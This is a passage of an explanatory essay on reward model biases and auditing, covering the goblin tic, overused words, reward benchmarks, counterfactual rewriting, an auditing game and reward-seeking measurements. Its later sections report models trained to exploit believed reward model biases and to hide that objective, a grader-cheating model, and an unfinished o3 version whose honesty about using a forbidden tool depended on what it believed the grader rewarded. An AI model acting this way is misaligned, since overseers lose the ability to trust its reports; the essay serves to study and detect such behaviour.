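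The comparison can't show that the reward favoured the word itself. Responses with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Counterfactual pairs, in which only the goblin is replaced with a plainer image, could settle this. Training reinforces the goblins in the policy either way, but the distinction matters for the repair, because a reward for playfulness in general could produce another tic once the goblins are gone. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

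### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. To find out why, OpenAI tracked the creature words during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

If "goblin" is 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere, an equal relative rise is much smaller elsewhere in absolute terms. For example, if the share of responses with a goblin tripled from 1% to 3% under Nerdy, the same tripling elsewhere would be from about 0.013% to 0.04%. A simple explanation that fits this pattern is that training multiplied the odds of the word by a similar factor whatever the prompt was. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training, and the timing supports this. A stronger test would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and see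 whether the rise disappears, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next. OpenAI reuses some of the responses its models write during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the reward makes goblins more common in those responses, the next round of fine-tuning trains the model to mention goblins as a normal part of good writing. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

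GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on that personality's prompt. It is unclear whether GPT-5.5 learned the habit from the reused examples, from the Nerdy reward itself if that was still part of its training, or from both.

A controlled experiment makes it credible that such a habit could spread through training data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to bring up goblins. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in its fine-tuning data to feature goblins. For another 5% of prompts, in the preference data, they made new pairs in which the chosen response had goblins and the rejected one didn't. The trained model brought up goblins in about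 half of its responses on a standard set of test tasks. This training taught the habit much more strongly than stray goblins in reused outputs would, so the figure is weak evidence of how far the habit would have spread at OpenAI. The experiment does show that a trait in a small part of the data can appear far more often in the model's responses.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. For later training, the company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data. Neither step could fix the problem in GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of goblins, pigeons or any other animals unless clearly relevant to the request. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction.

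### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI's account gives only relative increases. A rise of 175% could take "goblin" from 4 responses in a million to 11, or from 4 in a thousand to 11. Only the second would be hard for a regular user to miss. The complaints suggest that the habit had become quite visible by March, but people who had just seen the word several times were the most likely to complain.

The company also doesn't say how much higher the reward was with creature words, only how often it was higher. Without that figure and the strength of the penalty, nobody outside the company can check whether the reward accounts for the whole rise.

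The most important omission for understanding reward models is the kind of reward used. If it was a reward model trained on people's choices, the taste for creatures could have come from raters who liked mentions of goblins, from something that accompanied goblins in the preferred answers, or from the underlying pretrained model. If it was a language model prompted with a description of the Nerdy style, its interpretation of "playful" would have been enough to produce the taste, even if no rater liked goblins. The episode is firm evidence that a reward can carry an unintended taste into released models, but it counts as a failure of premise 1 or 2 only if human choices were involved.

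### A shared taste and an unwanted one

Users partly shared the taste for flattery. They favoured the flattering version in the A/B test, and the complaints came after it was released to everyone. The users who favoured it may have changed their minds after a few days of praise, or the complaints may have come from people who never liked it. Whether the flattery counts as a bias depends on whether the standard is users' votes or the Model Spec.

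Users who picked Nerdy wanted a playful tone but hadn't asked for goblins, and no published guideline calls for creatures. Still, OpenAI acknowledges that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so a rater who saw one such answer would have had no strong reason to mark it down. The problem is the repetition across responses, which scoring them one at a time can't detect.

The difference affected how OpenAI found each problem. User data helped hide the flattery because it measured users' approval, which training had rewarded too heavily. Users' complaints prompted the first investigation of the goblins, while the company's evaluations and training metrics showed nothing unusual. In both cases, a few people noticed something wrong in the model's answers before any metric showed a problem.

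The repairs also differed. Restoring the old version of GPT-4o ended the first episode within days, but any long-term fix involves a trade-off, because votes that reward flattery also contain real information about bad answers. Removing the Nerdy reward meant giving up a personality used for 2.5% of responses. The data was harder to fix, because the next model had already been trained on outputs with the habit.

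### "Delve" and other overused words

Readers had noticed that chatbots overuse certain words long before the goblin case. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had spiked since 2020 without an obvious reason, then kept the 21 that ChatGPT also overused when it wrote abstracts. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words between 2020 and 2024. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) extends this kind of analysis beyond English and warns that AI-influenced text in future training data may amplify the shifts. This would be the same kind of feedback loop as in the goblin case, but across the whole internet.

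Juzek and Ward tried to find the cause by elimination. The words were much less common in news, Wikipedia and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so the pretraining text is an unlikely source. In a collection of regional varieties of English, they found no support for the popular theory that the words came from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria. They also measured how predictable different abstracts were to two versions of Llama 2. Human and ChatGPT abstracts were about equally predictable to the pretrained version, but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to the chat version. The chat version had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so either could be responsible.

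The first test with human raters was inconclusive. The 201 participants, all from India, showed no significant preference overall. They tended to reject abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because the word already had a bad reputation by then.

A follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared how the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model completed the same abstracts.

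| Word | Pretrained (per million words) | Instruction-tuned (per million words) |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |

The direction is clear, but some of the ratios are unreliable. The pretrained model's text came to 2.3 million words, so a rate of 0.6 per million means "nuanced" occurred once or twice.

The researchers then asked people in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines to choose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of these words and one with few. People chose the one with more 52.4% of the time. A preference this small would give a reward gap of only about 0.1, but strong optimisation could still turn that gap into a large change in word use.

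The evidence for any preference is weaker than the paper suggests. Its main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the rate differs from zero, not from the 50% expected by chance. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 52.4% is roughly 1.5 standard errors from an even split, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. When the version with more of these words contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, people chose it only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that readers had become wary of the word, as with "delve". If so, we can't infer from today's raters what raters liked when developers collected the original data.

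Even if raters clearly preferred these words, we would still have to ask whose taste should count. Juzek and Ward point out that the people who rate answers for AI companies are often young and live in the Global South, while most complaints about "delve" come from the Global North. Almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Raters may have been rewarding English as they use it, or skimming unfamiliar text and treating scholarly words as a sign of quality.

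Better evidence for the role of rewards comes from a study of a sentence construction. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models used 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers. The human figure is based on only 38 occurrences, in answers to different prompts. They paired each original sentence with a version reordered to "Y, not X". Where the contrast was correct but unneeded, three of five open reward models scored the original order higher in 68% to 77% of the pairs that weren't ties. A fourth favoured it less strongly, and the fifth favoured the reordered version. Two recent LLM judges also tended to favour the original, equally so whether or not the context called for a contrast.

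Peng and colleagues found the same bias in training data. In two public preference datasets, chosen answers were 15% and 26% more likely, in relative terms, to contain the construction than rejected ones. In open models, the construction became more common after supervised fine-tuning in all five families, and more common again after DPO in the two families with a DPO checkpoint to test. But ten of the twelve open checkpoints still used it less often than people do, so these published training recipes don't reproduce the overuse found in commercial models.

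The rise during supervised fine-tuning is evidence against blaming preference training alone. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that fine-tuning data gave the Tülu 3 models quirks, which later preference training and reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened and sometimes suppressed, with no clear pattern. But developers often fine-tune on text from earlier models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, so a habit that appears at this stage may have started in an older model's reward. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on the English form of the construction, calls RLHF "probably the decisive" source, but it relies on Juzek and Ward's first study, which left the question open.

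Peng and colleagues describe an experiment that could separate the stages. Researchers would start from one fine-tuned model, edit the preference pairs so that they differ only in whether the construction is present, and repeat the training several times. Bhalla and colleagues' goblin experiment came close, but they planted the habit in both stages and made it far more conspicuous than an extra "delve".

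## Auditing a reward model and the model trained on it

Auditors can look for an unwanted taste in the reward model, before training passes it to the policy, or in the policy afterwards. The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on a benchmark, but a reward model with a strong taste for style can do well on many benchmarks.

### What accuracy scores miss

*RewardBench* (2024) is a collection of prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model's accuracy is the share of these pairs where it gives the chosen response the higher score, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

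How to interpret this accuracy depends on where the responses come from. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-Bench* that benchmark builders often save money by taking the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. The two models usually differ in style too. If the strong model's response is longer in 90% of pairs, a reward model that always preferred the longer response would score 90%. This may partly explain why, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), higher RewardBench scores among the top reward models went with worse policies after training.

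RM-Bench varies style and substance separately. For most of its roughly 1,300 prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a correct response and one with an error. It then produced three versions of each: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" comparisons, the same style as the incorrect one in the three "normal" comparisons, and the less elaborate style in the three "hard" comparisons.

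In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a sentence that correctly says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. A longer version of the wrong sentence, with an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
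| Skywork-Reward, Llama 8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Gemma 9B trained on the older Skywork data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

A reward model that ignored style would have about the same accuracy in all three columns. The first Skywork model had the best average in 2024 but did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons. SOLAR has the opposite pattern, which suggests a taste for short or plain answers. A high score on the hard comparisons can therefore also come from a taste, so the differences between the columns are more informative than any single column.

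The Gemma row comes from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which used the same kind of preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues traced. An earlier reward model had labelled most of that data. The result is close to the 2024 one despite the different base model, so the data probably explains much of the problem. Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork models, report far better results for their second series, but its smallest model is still barely better than guessing on the hard comparisons.

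RM-Bench also seems to predict the quality of trained policies better than RewardBench (correlations of 0.55 and 0.21, respectively). However, this comparison used only four reward models, and the higher correlation narrowly missed statistical significance.

Length and Markdown are only two features of style, and *RewardBench 2* includes a more general test. It uses 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that have many correct answers. The reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring correct answers. If a reward model gives "red" 5, "indigo" 3 and the incorrect answer "brown" 2, the order is right, but training would push the policy from "indigo" to "red" harder than from "brown" to "indigo". The Llama-based Skywork-V2 model has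 the highest overall score on RewardBench 2, 84.1, but it scores 81.2 on this part, where the best model scores 90.6.

That Skywork model does well on every test so far, but Wang and colleagues found that it has a taste for triple spaces, and it is one of the five models whose persistent biases *One Bias After Another* examines. Benchmarks can miss such tastes because they only test for the ones their designers thought of.

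### Changing one feature at a time

Auditors can search preference data for features that predict raters' choices, or use the reward model to score every possible one-word answer. Neither method shows how changing one feature of an ordinary response affects its reward.

One way to test whether a reward model favors a feature is to compare the average reward of responses with and without it. OpenAI did something similar when it compared responses with and without goblins. This comparison can mislead because the two groups usually differ in other ways. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of negative texts that happen to contain more typos than positive ones. A reward model that marks down typos will then appear to mark down negativity.

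The quantity we want is the average effect of changing the feature alone,

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_0)\big],$$

where $y_1$ and $y_0$ are the same response with and without the feature. Usually only one of them exists, so auditors ask a language model to write the other. But language models rarely change just one thing. They also correct spelling and tidy formatting, and the reward can change for those reasons too.

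Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with a feature that shouldn't matter, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They put typos into the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to change the opening and nothing else. One review went through these stages:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten | No | No | −5.6 |
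| Rewritten back | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because neither has typos.

RATE always compares two rewrites. If the original has the feature, the language model removes it and then restores it. If the original lacks the feature, the model adds it and then removes it:

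$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\text{removed, then restored}) - R(\text{removed}) & \text{if the original has the feature,} \\ R(\text{added}) - R(\text{added, then removed}) & \text{if it doesn't.} \end{cases}$$

The average of $\delta$ estimates the effect. To see why, suppose the reward is a sum $g + h$, where $g$ depends on the feature and on everything the rewriter leaves alone, and $h$ depends on whatever else the rewriter alters. If the rewriter makes the same kinds of extra changes when adding the feature as when removing it, $h$ has the same average in both versions and cancels, leaving only the change in $g$.

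Both assumptions can fail. The first probably fails for length, because a rewriter has to invent material to lengthen an answer and drop material to shorten it. The second, that the two parts simply add together, fails for formality if typos lower the reward more in a formal answer than in a casual one.

In the vowel test, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the other two methods' estimates moved further from zero. On real reward models, simple averages gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than RATE did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known length bias may be mostly the result of poor measurement. That seems too strong as a general conclusion, because Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared two rewrites with each other, and their reward models still chose the longer version far more often than people did.

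The effect of adding a feature to responses that lack it can also differ from the effect of removing it from responses that have it. I think the effect of adding it matters more for predicting drift, because training spreads the feature to responses that would otherwise lack it. The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60 in 2024.

Using several rewriters reduces a different error, which comes from the quirks of any one language model. Wang and colleagues used small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. For the same response and feature, the changes in reward from any two rewriters correlated at only about 0.5, so a single pair of responses is weak evidence. Adding rewriters can't remove a habit that all of them share, such as correcting typos, but double rewriting can if the habit doesn't depend on the direction of the change.

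### An automated search for biases

Counterfactual pairs test a taste that somebody already suspects. Wang and colleagues built a program that also comes up with the suspicions. Working on one topic at a time, it looks for features that raise the average reward ($R(A) > 0$) but that a judge picks less than half the time ($J(A) < 0.5$):

1. Six open language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
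2. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt and proposes features that separate high scores from low ones. It sees the scores in reverse, so it looks for faults in the answers that the reward model preferred. After merging similar proposals, the program keeps 64.
3. A rewriter adds each feature to existing answers, and the reward model's scores give $R(A)$.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the same pairs, which gives $J(A)$.
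5. The program keeps the features with the best combinations of high $R(A)$ and low $J(A)$.
6. A language model writes four variations of each surviving feature, and the program returns to step 3. After five rounds it has tested 320 features.
7. All three rewriters make new pairs from prompts that the search hasn't used. A feature passes if the reward model significantly favours it and the judge significantly rejects it. The researchers then remove duplicates and anything that people wouldn't mind.

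Wang and colleagues ran this on the Llama-based Skywork-V2 model, with 20 topics. Seven topics produced a total of 17 candidates. In a final, stricter test on fresh prompts, 10 of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and the judge. These are some of the 17:

| Topic of the prompts | Feature | Reward model favours it | Judge rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotes a named official or agency without a citation | Yes | Yes |
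| Unethical behaviour | Describes mistakes that lead to discovery | Yes | Yes |
| Conspiracy theories | Praises vigilance as responsible scepticism | Yes | Yes |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests professional support if the topic causes distress | Yes | Yes |
| Python debugging | Ends with "Hope this helps!" | Yes | No |
| TikTok ideas | Uses long bullets instead of short, punchy lines | No | Yes |

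The taste for triple spaces shows what the repeated variation adds. One of the sampled answers about politics contained a typo, and the search developed it as follows:

| Step | Feature | $R(A)$ | $J(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

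The first two features lowered the reward, so a search that kept only features that already raised it would have stopped there. Each figure comes from a small batch of prompts, so the drop from 0.91 to 0.41 may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also compared this search with two shallower ones that tested the same number of features. The deepest search found the most, but they ran each version only once.

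The most worrying result is that the reward model favored invented facts. The search had found that it favored unsourced quotations in answers about events that never happened. The researchers suspected a broader problem and wrote their own feature for specific, subtly false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, while the judge preferred the version with them in only 16% of pairs. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 predicts that 93% of raters would choose the version with invented details. Some raters might if they couldn't know the event was fictional, but developers don't want a policy to learn to invent details.

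The measured effect of lists can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Presenting an answer as a list raised the reward by 2.30 on how-to questions, but by only 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts, which is indistinguishable from zero. An auditor who used only the mixture would have concluded that lists don't affect this model's reward. Readers of a how-to guide may well want numbered steps, so the taste for lists isn't necessarily a bias, but a policy could still learn it from how-to prompts and use lists in answers to other kinds of prompts.

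The measurements have a weakness that RATE was designed to avoid. Most of the features were rare, so Wang and colleagues saved money by treating the original answer as the version without the feature. They therefore compared an original with a single rewrite, and the measured effect includes the effect of anything else that all three rewriters changed. Another language model gave the vast majority of pairs 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the feature, which suggests that other changes were usually small. For triple spaces, a few lines of code could remove the remaining doubt by inserting the spaces and changing nothing else.

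The search can also miss biases. To test this, the researchers planted biases toward three features, such as opening with "Sure". The program proposed the right feature most often when some of the sampled answers had it and others didn't. A habit found in one answer in a thousand, as creature words might have been early on, would probably never appear in the sample. The program could then find it only by luck, through a variation on something else.

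*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's choices, instead of starting a new search each time. The explainer reads two responses and names features that might explain why their rewards differ. A feature counts as confirmed if adding it to the lower-scoring response raises the reward and removing it from the higher-scoring one lowers it. The explainer is then trained on which of its explanations passed this test.

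Explanations from GPT-4o passed both checks 35–38% of the time, depending on the reward model, while the best trained explainers reached 41–48%. About 25% would pass if each edit moved the reward up or down at random, so the improvement is real but modest. Because even the best explainers failed more than half the time, plausible explanations of a reward model's preference should be tested before anyone relies on them.

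### The judge's own tastes

The main weakness of Wang and colleagues' method is that the judge is a language model with its own biases. They expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as it is capable, because the biases they found are clearly undesirable. That is convincing for triple spaces and invented quotations, but less so for suggesting professional support. A developer might well include this in its guidelines for responding to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory. When the judge rejects a feature that the developer wants, the method wrongly reports it as a bias.

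The opposite error is harder to notice. If the judge shares a taste with the reward model, $J(A)$ rises above 0.5 and the program discards the feature. Peng and colleagues found one such shared taste, for "not X, but Y", in both LLM judges and several reward models. Overlap is especially likely for the Skywork-V2 models, because language models supplied most of their training labels. The search is therefore least likely to find the tastes that language models share, which may be the ones readers notice most in chatbots.

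People could check the final list with moderate effort, since three readers each judging 100 pairs for each of the 17 candidates would make 5,100 judgements. This would correct false alarms but would not recover features the program had already discarded because of the judge. To recover those, people would also have to assess the features with the highest $R(A)$, regardless of how the judge rated them. RewardExplainer can find what a reward model favours without a judge, but someone still has to decide which of its findings are unrelated to quality.

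### Why the policy needs its own audit

Even a perfect audit of a reward model on a fixed set of responses wouldn't show what a policy will learn from it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for attempts to remove a bias. No score computed on a fixed audit set can distinguish an attempt that worked from one that moved the bias to another feature, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response in the set.

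Suppose no response in the audit set expresses extreme confidence. Two reward models could then give the same score to every response in the set, even if one of them gives extreme confidence very high scores. Any measure based on the set would be the same for both, but a policy trained against the model that rewards extreme confidence would soon write that way. In this case, premise 4, that a reward model still scores unfamiliar responses by the raters' reasons, fails.

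Lamparth and colleagues also prove that auditors can tell the outcomes apart if they examine what the optimised policy writes and track several features at once. They recommend applying either training or best-of-n sampling to at least two starting models and reporting how length, confidence and flattery change. Best-of-n sampling takes fewer resources because it doesn't require training a policy.

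Unlike with a reward model, an auditor can observe a policy's real behaviour but has no single number to test. The cause of a strange habit may also lie several training steps back.

### An auditing game with invented biases

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find such a cause. A team at Anthropic deliberately gave a language model a hidden flaw, and other teams tried to discover it.

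The flaw involved 52 invented biases of reward models. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it didn't belong in the dish, and lower scores to responses that recommended seeing a doctor. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, now a very old model, on artificial news articles, memos and paper abstracts that described these biases as the findings of an Oxford study. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train the model to act on 47 of them. The other five, including a supposed bias toward poems that end with rhyming lines about the poem itself, appeared only in the documents.

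After training, the model also acted on the five biases that the researchers had held out, and even on new ones. For example, when it read a news article about reward models' supposed preference for code blocks, it sometimes added an unnecessary code block to its next answer. It did this much less when the article attributed the preference to another group, such as mathematicians. A version trained without the artificial documents showed far less of this behaviour. Marks and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general objective, to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

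They also trained it to hide this. One of the 52 biases was a supposed tendency of reward models to give extremely low scores to any response admitting that such flaws affected a model's behaviour.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, a team had to identify more than 90% of the biases and explain one odd behaviour, the lines about the poem.

| Team | Access | Working hours, all members | Result |
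|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, interpretability tools | 1.5 | Succeeded |
| 2 | Model weights, training data, interpretability tools | 31 | Succeeded |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Succeeded |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 70 | Failed |

(The hours for the first three teams run until they discovered the documents about the invented biases.)

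Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, the tool that Movva and colleagues applied to preference data, to break down the model's internal activity into features. A researcher on team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI "that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which features became active. One of them was also active on the documents about reward models, which led the team directly to the answer.

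Team 3 didn't use the weights in practice. It wrote the start of the model's reply, including a made-up scratchpad in which the model planned what not to mention, and let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team terms it could search for in the training data. But the team had already found the documents moments earlier by searching for a fictional person's name, a shortcut that wouldn't exist in a real audit.

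Team 4, whose researchers came from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. They noticed many of the model's quirks but couldn't rule out that someone had simply trained the model to have each one. Anyone who studies a commercial chatbot from outside is in roughly the same position.

These successes are weaker evidence that audits can uncover a real reward model's tastes than they might seem. All three teams won by finding documents that stated the biases outright, which made up about one in every 10,000 documents in the training text they received. No such documents explain why a real reward model favours long answers. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a simple search by meaning could have replaced the sparse autoencoder in the fastest solution. The game was harder than an ordinary audit in one respect, because its model had been trained to hide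 the source of its habits and most real policies haven't. The four teams also differed in size and experience, so the hours they took are a poor guide to which tools work best.

Unlike this model, an ordinary policy can drift towards lists just because lists earned more reward, without representing anything about reward models. Such a policy would not change its behaviour after reading an article about a new bias.

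### A public copy and a quicker search

Few outsiders can study Anthropic's model, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy based on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). They used the same artificial documents but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. Their model also acted on the five held-out biases.

Marks and colleagues got their model to reveal information about reward models in 11.4% of samples by having it continue a third-person description of a misbehaving assistant. On the copy, this method and an automated interrogator both had success rates near zero. Examining the copy's internals was more promising. One feature from a public sparse autoencoder became active when the model recommended films, quoted a country's population or urged people to vote, all of which the invented biases reward. The researchers didn't run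 another auditing game, so they can't say whether a team would have noticed this feature. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mostly to chemistry and technology, which could easily mislead an auditor.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a faster way into the same model. Their method compares a trained model with the version from before training, while both read ordinary web text. At each position in the text, a language model gives every token $v$ a raw score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The method computes the difference

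$$\Delta^v = \ell^v_{\text{after}} - \ell^v_{\text{before}}$$

and records the 100 tokens with the largest increases. After about 30,000 positions, it ranks tokens by how often they appeared in these lists. A model that has learned something about chocolate gives the word a slightly higher score even in a text about football, usually far too slight an increase to show in what the model writes.

The top of the list included "AI", "Kotlin", "chocolate", "atomic" and "decimal". Kocher and colleagues matched the listed tokens to at least a third of the 52 biases without asking the model about any of them. Spanish and multilingual texts produced colour words, which match a held-out bias about colour words in Spanish answers.

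A token suggests a subject but not what the model does with it. "JavaScript" is on the list because reward models supposedly penalise semicolons in JavaScript code, and nobody could guess that from the word alone. Kocher and colleagues knew the 52 biases when they made the matches, so an auditor who didn't know them would recognise fewer. The colour words also suggest that much of the signal comes from the artificial documents, since the later training stages left out the colour bias.

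Comparing the policy just before and just after reinforcement learning would be a better test for real preference drift. The method seems well suited to overused words such as "goblin" or "delve", and less suited to flattery, which has no typical vocabulary. It also needs the logits of both models, which companies rarely provide to outsiders.

### Testing whether a policy follows its grader

In the auditing game, researchers built a model that does what it believes reward models score highly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research looked for the same tendency, which they call reward-seeking, in models that nobody had designed to have it. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt suggests that a grader rewards even ones. The model works out what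 the grader would reward and answers 4.

Asking a model about its motives isn't a reliable test, and models may distrust claims in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues therefore change what the model believes. They train two copies of it on artificial documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a feature $f$, such as a compact way of writing loops in Python, and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the ordinary way. The other copy reads the reverse. The measure is

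$$\text{grader gap} = P(f \mid \text{grader wants } f) - P(f \mid \text{grader wants the opposite}).$$

If the first copy writes compact loops 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that follows the opposing authority has a negative gap. The test includes the opposing authority because a model might otherwise write compact loops assuming that users like them too.

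To check the measure, the researchers applied it to models with known tendencies. A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat its graders had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

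They then tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader grew as reinforcement learning went on. The gap stayed near zero when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it believes its grader rewards. It doesn't show that released models seek high scores from a preference-trained reward model. The o3 versions were unfinished, and the graders in the documents resembled the automatic checks that developers use for coding tasks. Training on the documents also changes the model the auditor is measuring.

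The most important result for audits comes from a test of honesty in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The researchers taught one copy of each version that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, and another that the grader rewards admitting failure. The early version behaved similarly under both beliefs, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on which one it held. An auditor who tested the late version only when it expected a reward for honesty would have overestimated its honesty.

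## Correcting a reward model's tastes

A developer who finds an unwanted taste can change the preference data, edit the trained reward model, or replace learned preferences with written criteria. A KL penalty or an ensemble of reward models can limit how far a policy exploits the taste, but neither removes a taste that all the models share.

### Changing the preference data

If the labels are the problem, the developer can reverse some of them. Voters on LMArena strongly favour answers over refusals, even when the request is toxic. Movva and colleagues took the response pairs that differed most in this respect, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of them, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the edited data. They tested it on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%. A model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, so it had learned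 to prefer unsafe answers. After 1,000 reversals the score was 46.2%, and accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark stayed within the margin of error.

A small, well-chosen set of labels can evidently change a reward model a lot, though this model still failed on more than half of the safety questions. A reward model trained on many refusals labelled as the better response could also score refusals of harmless requests higher, so a developer would need to test for that separately.

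Reversing labels makes less sense for length. When raters choose a longer answer because it is more complete, the label is right, but the reward model has wrongly learned to favor length itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore kept the original labels and added counterfactual pairs. They looked for training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. Each new pair consists of the original preferred response and the altered rejected one. They mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from changing too much, then trained the reward models further.

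On average, disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of test pairs, and RewardBench scores barely changed. But the results differed by feature:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

With about 100 test pairs per feature, the two increases could be chance, but we should also expect them from this method, because the response with the feature loses in every added pair. Suppose the data contain 1,000 pairs in which only one response uses a list, and the list wins 65.5% of them, as in the Skywork data. Adding 300 pairs in which the list loses lowers its win rate to 50%, which corresponds to a reward gap of about zero. Adding 1,000 lowers the win rate to 33%, and the reward model would then score the response with a list 0.72 lower than the one without.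 Before the extra training, these models favoured lists about as often as people did and flattery slightly less often, so there was no excess preference to remove.

### Removing one direction

Editing a finished reward model takes far less data than retraining it. *One Bias After Another* tests a simple way to do this. Just before it gives a score, a reward model has condensed the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. In most reward models, the reward head then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

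$$r = w \cdot h + b.$$

To find how the hidden state represents a feature such as wordiness, the researchers collect responses with and without it. They take the difference between the two average hidden states and scale it to length 1:

$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}} \rVert}.$$

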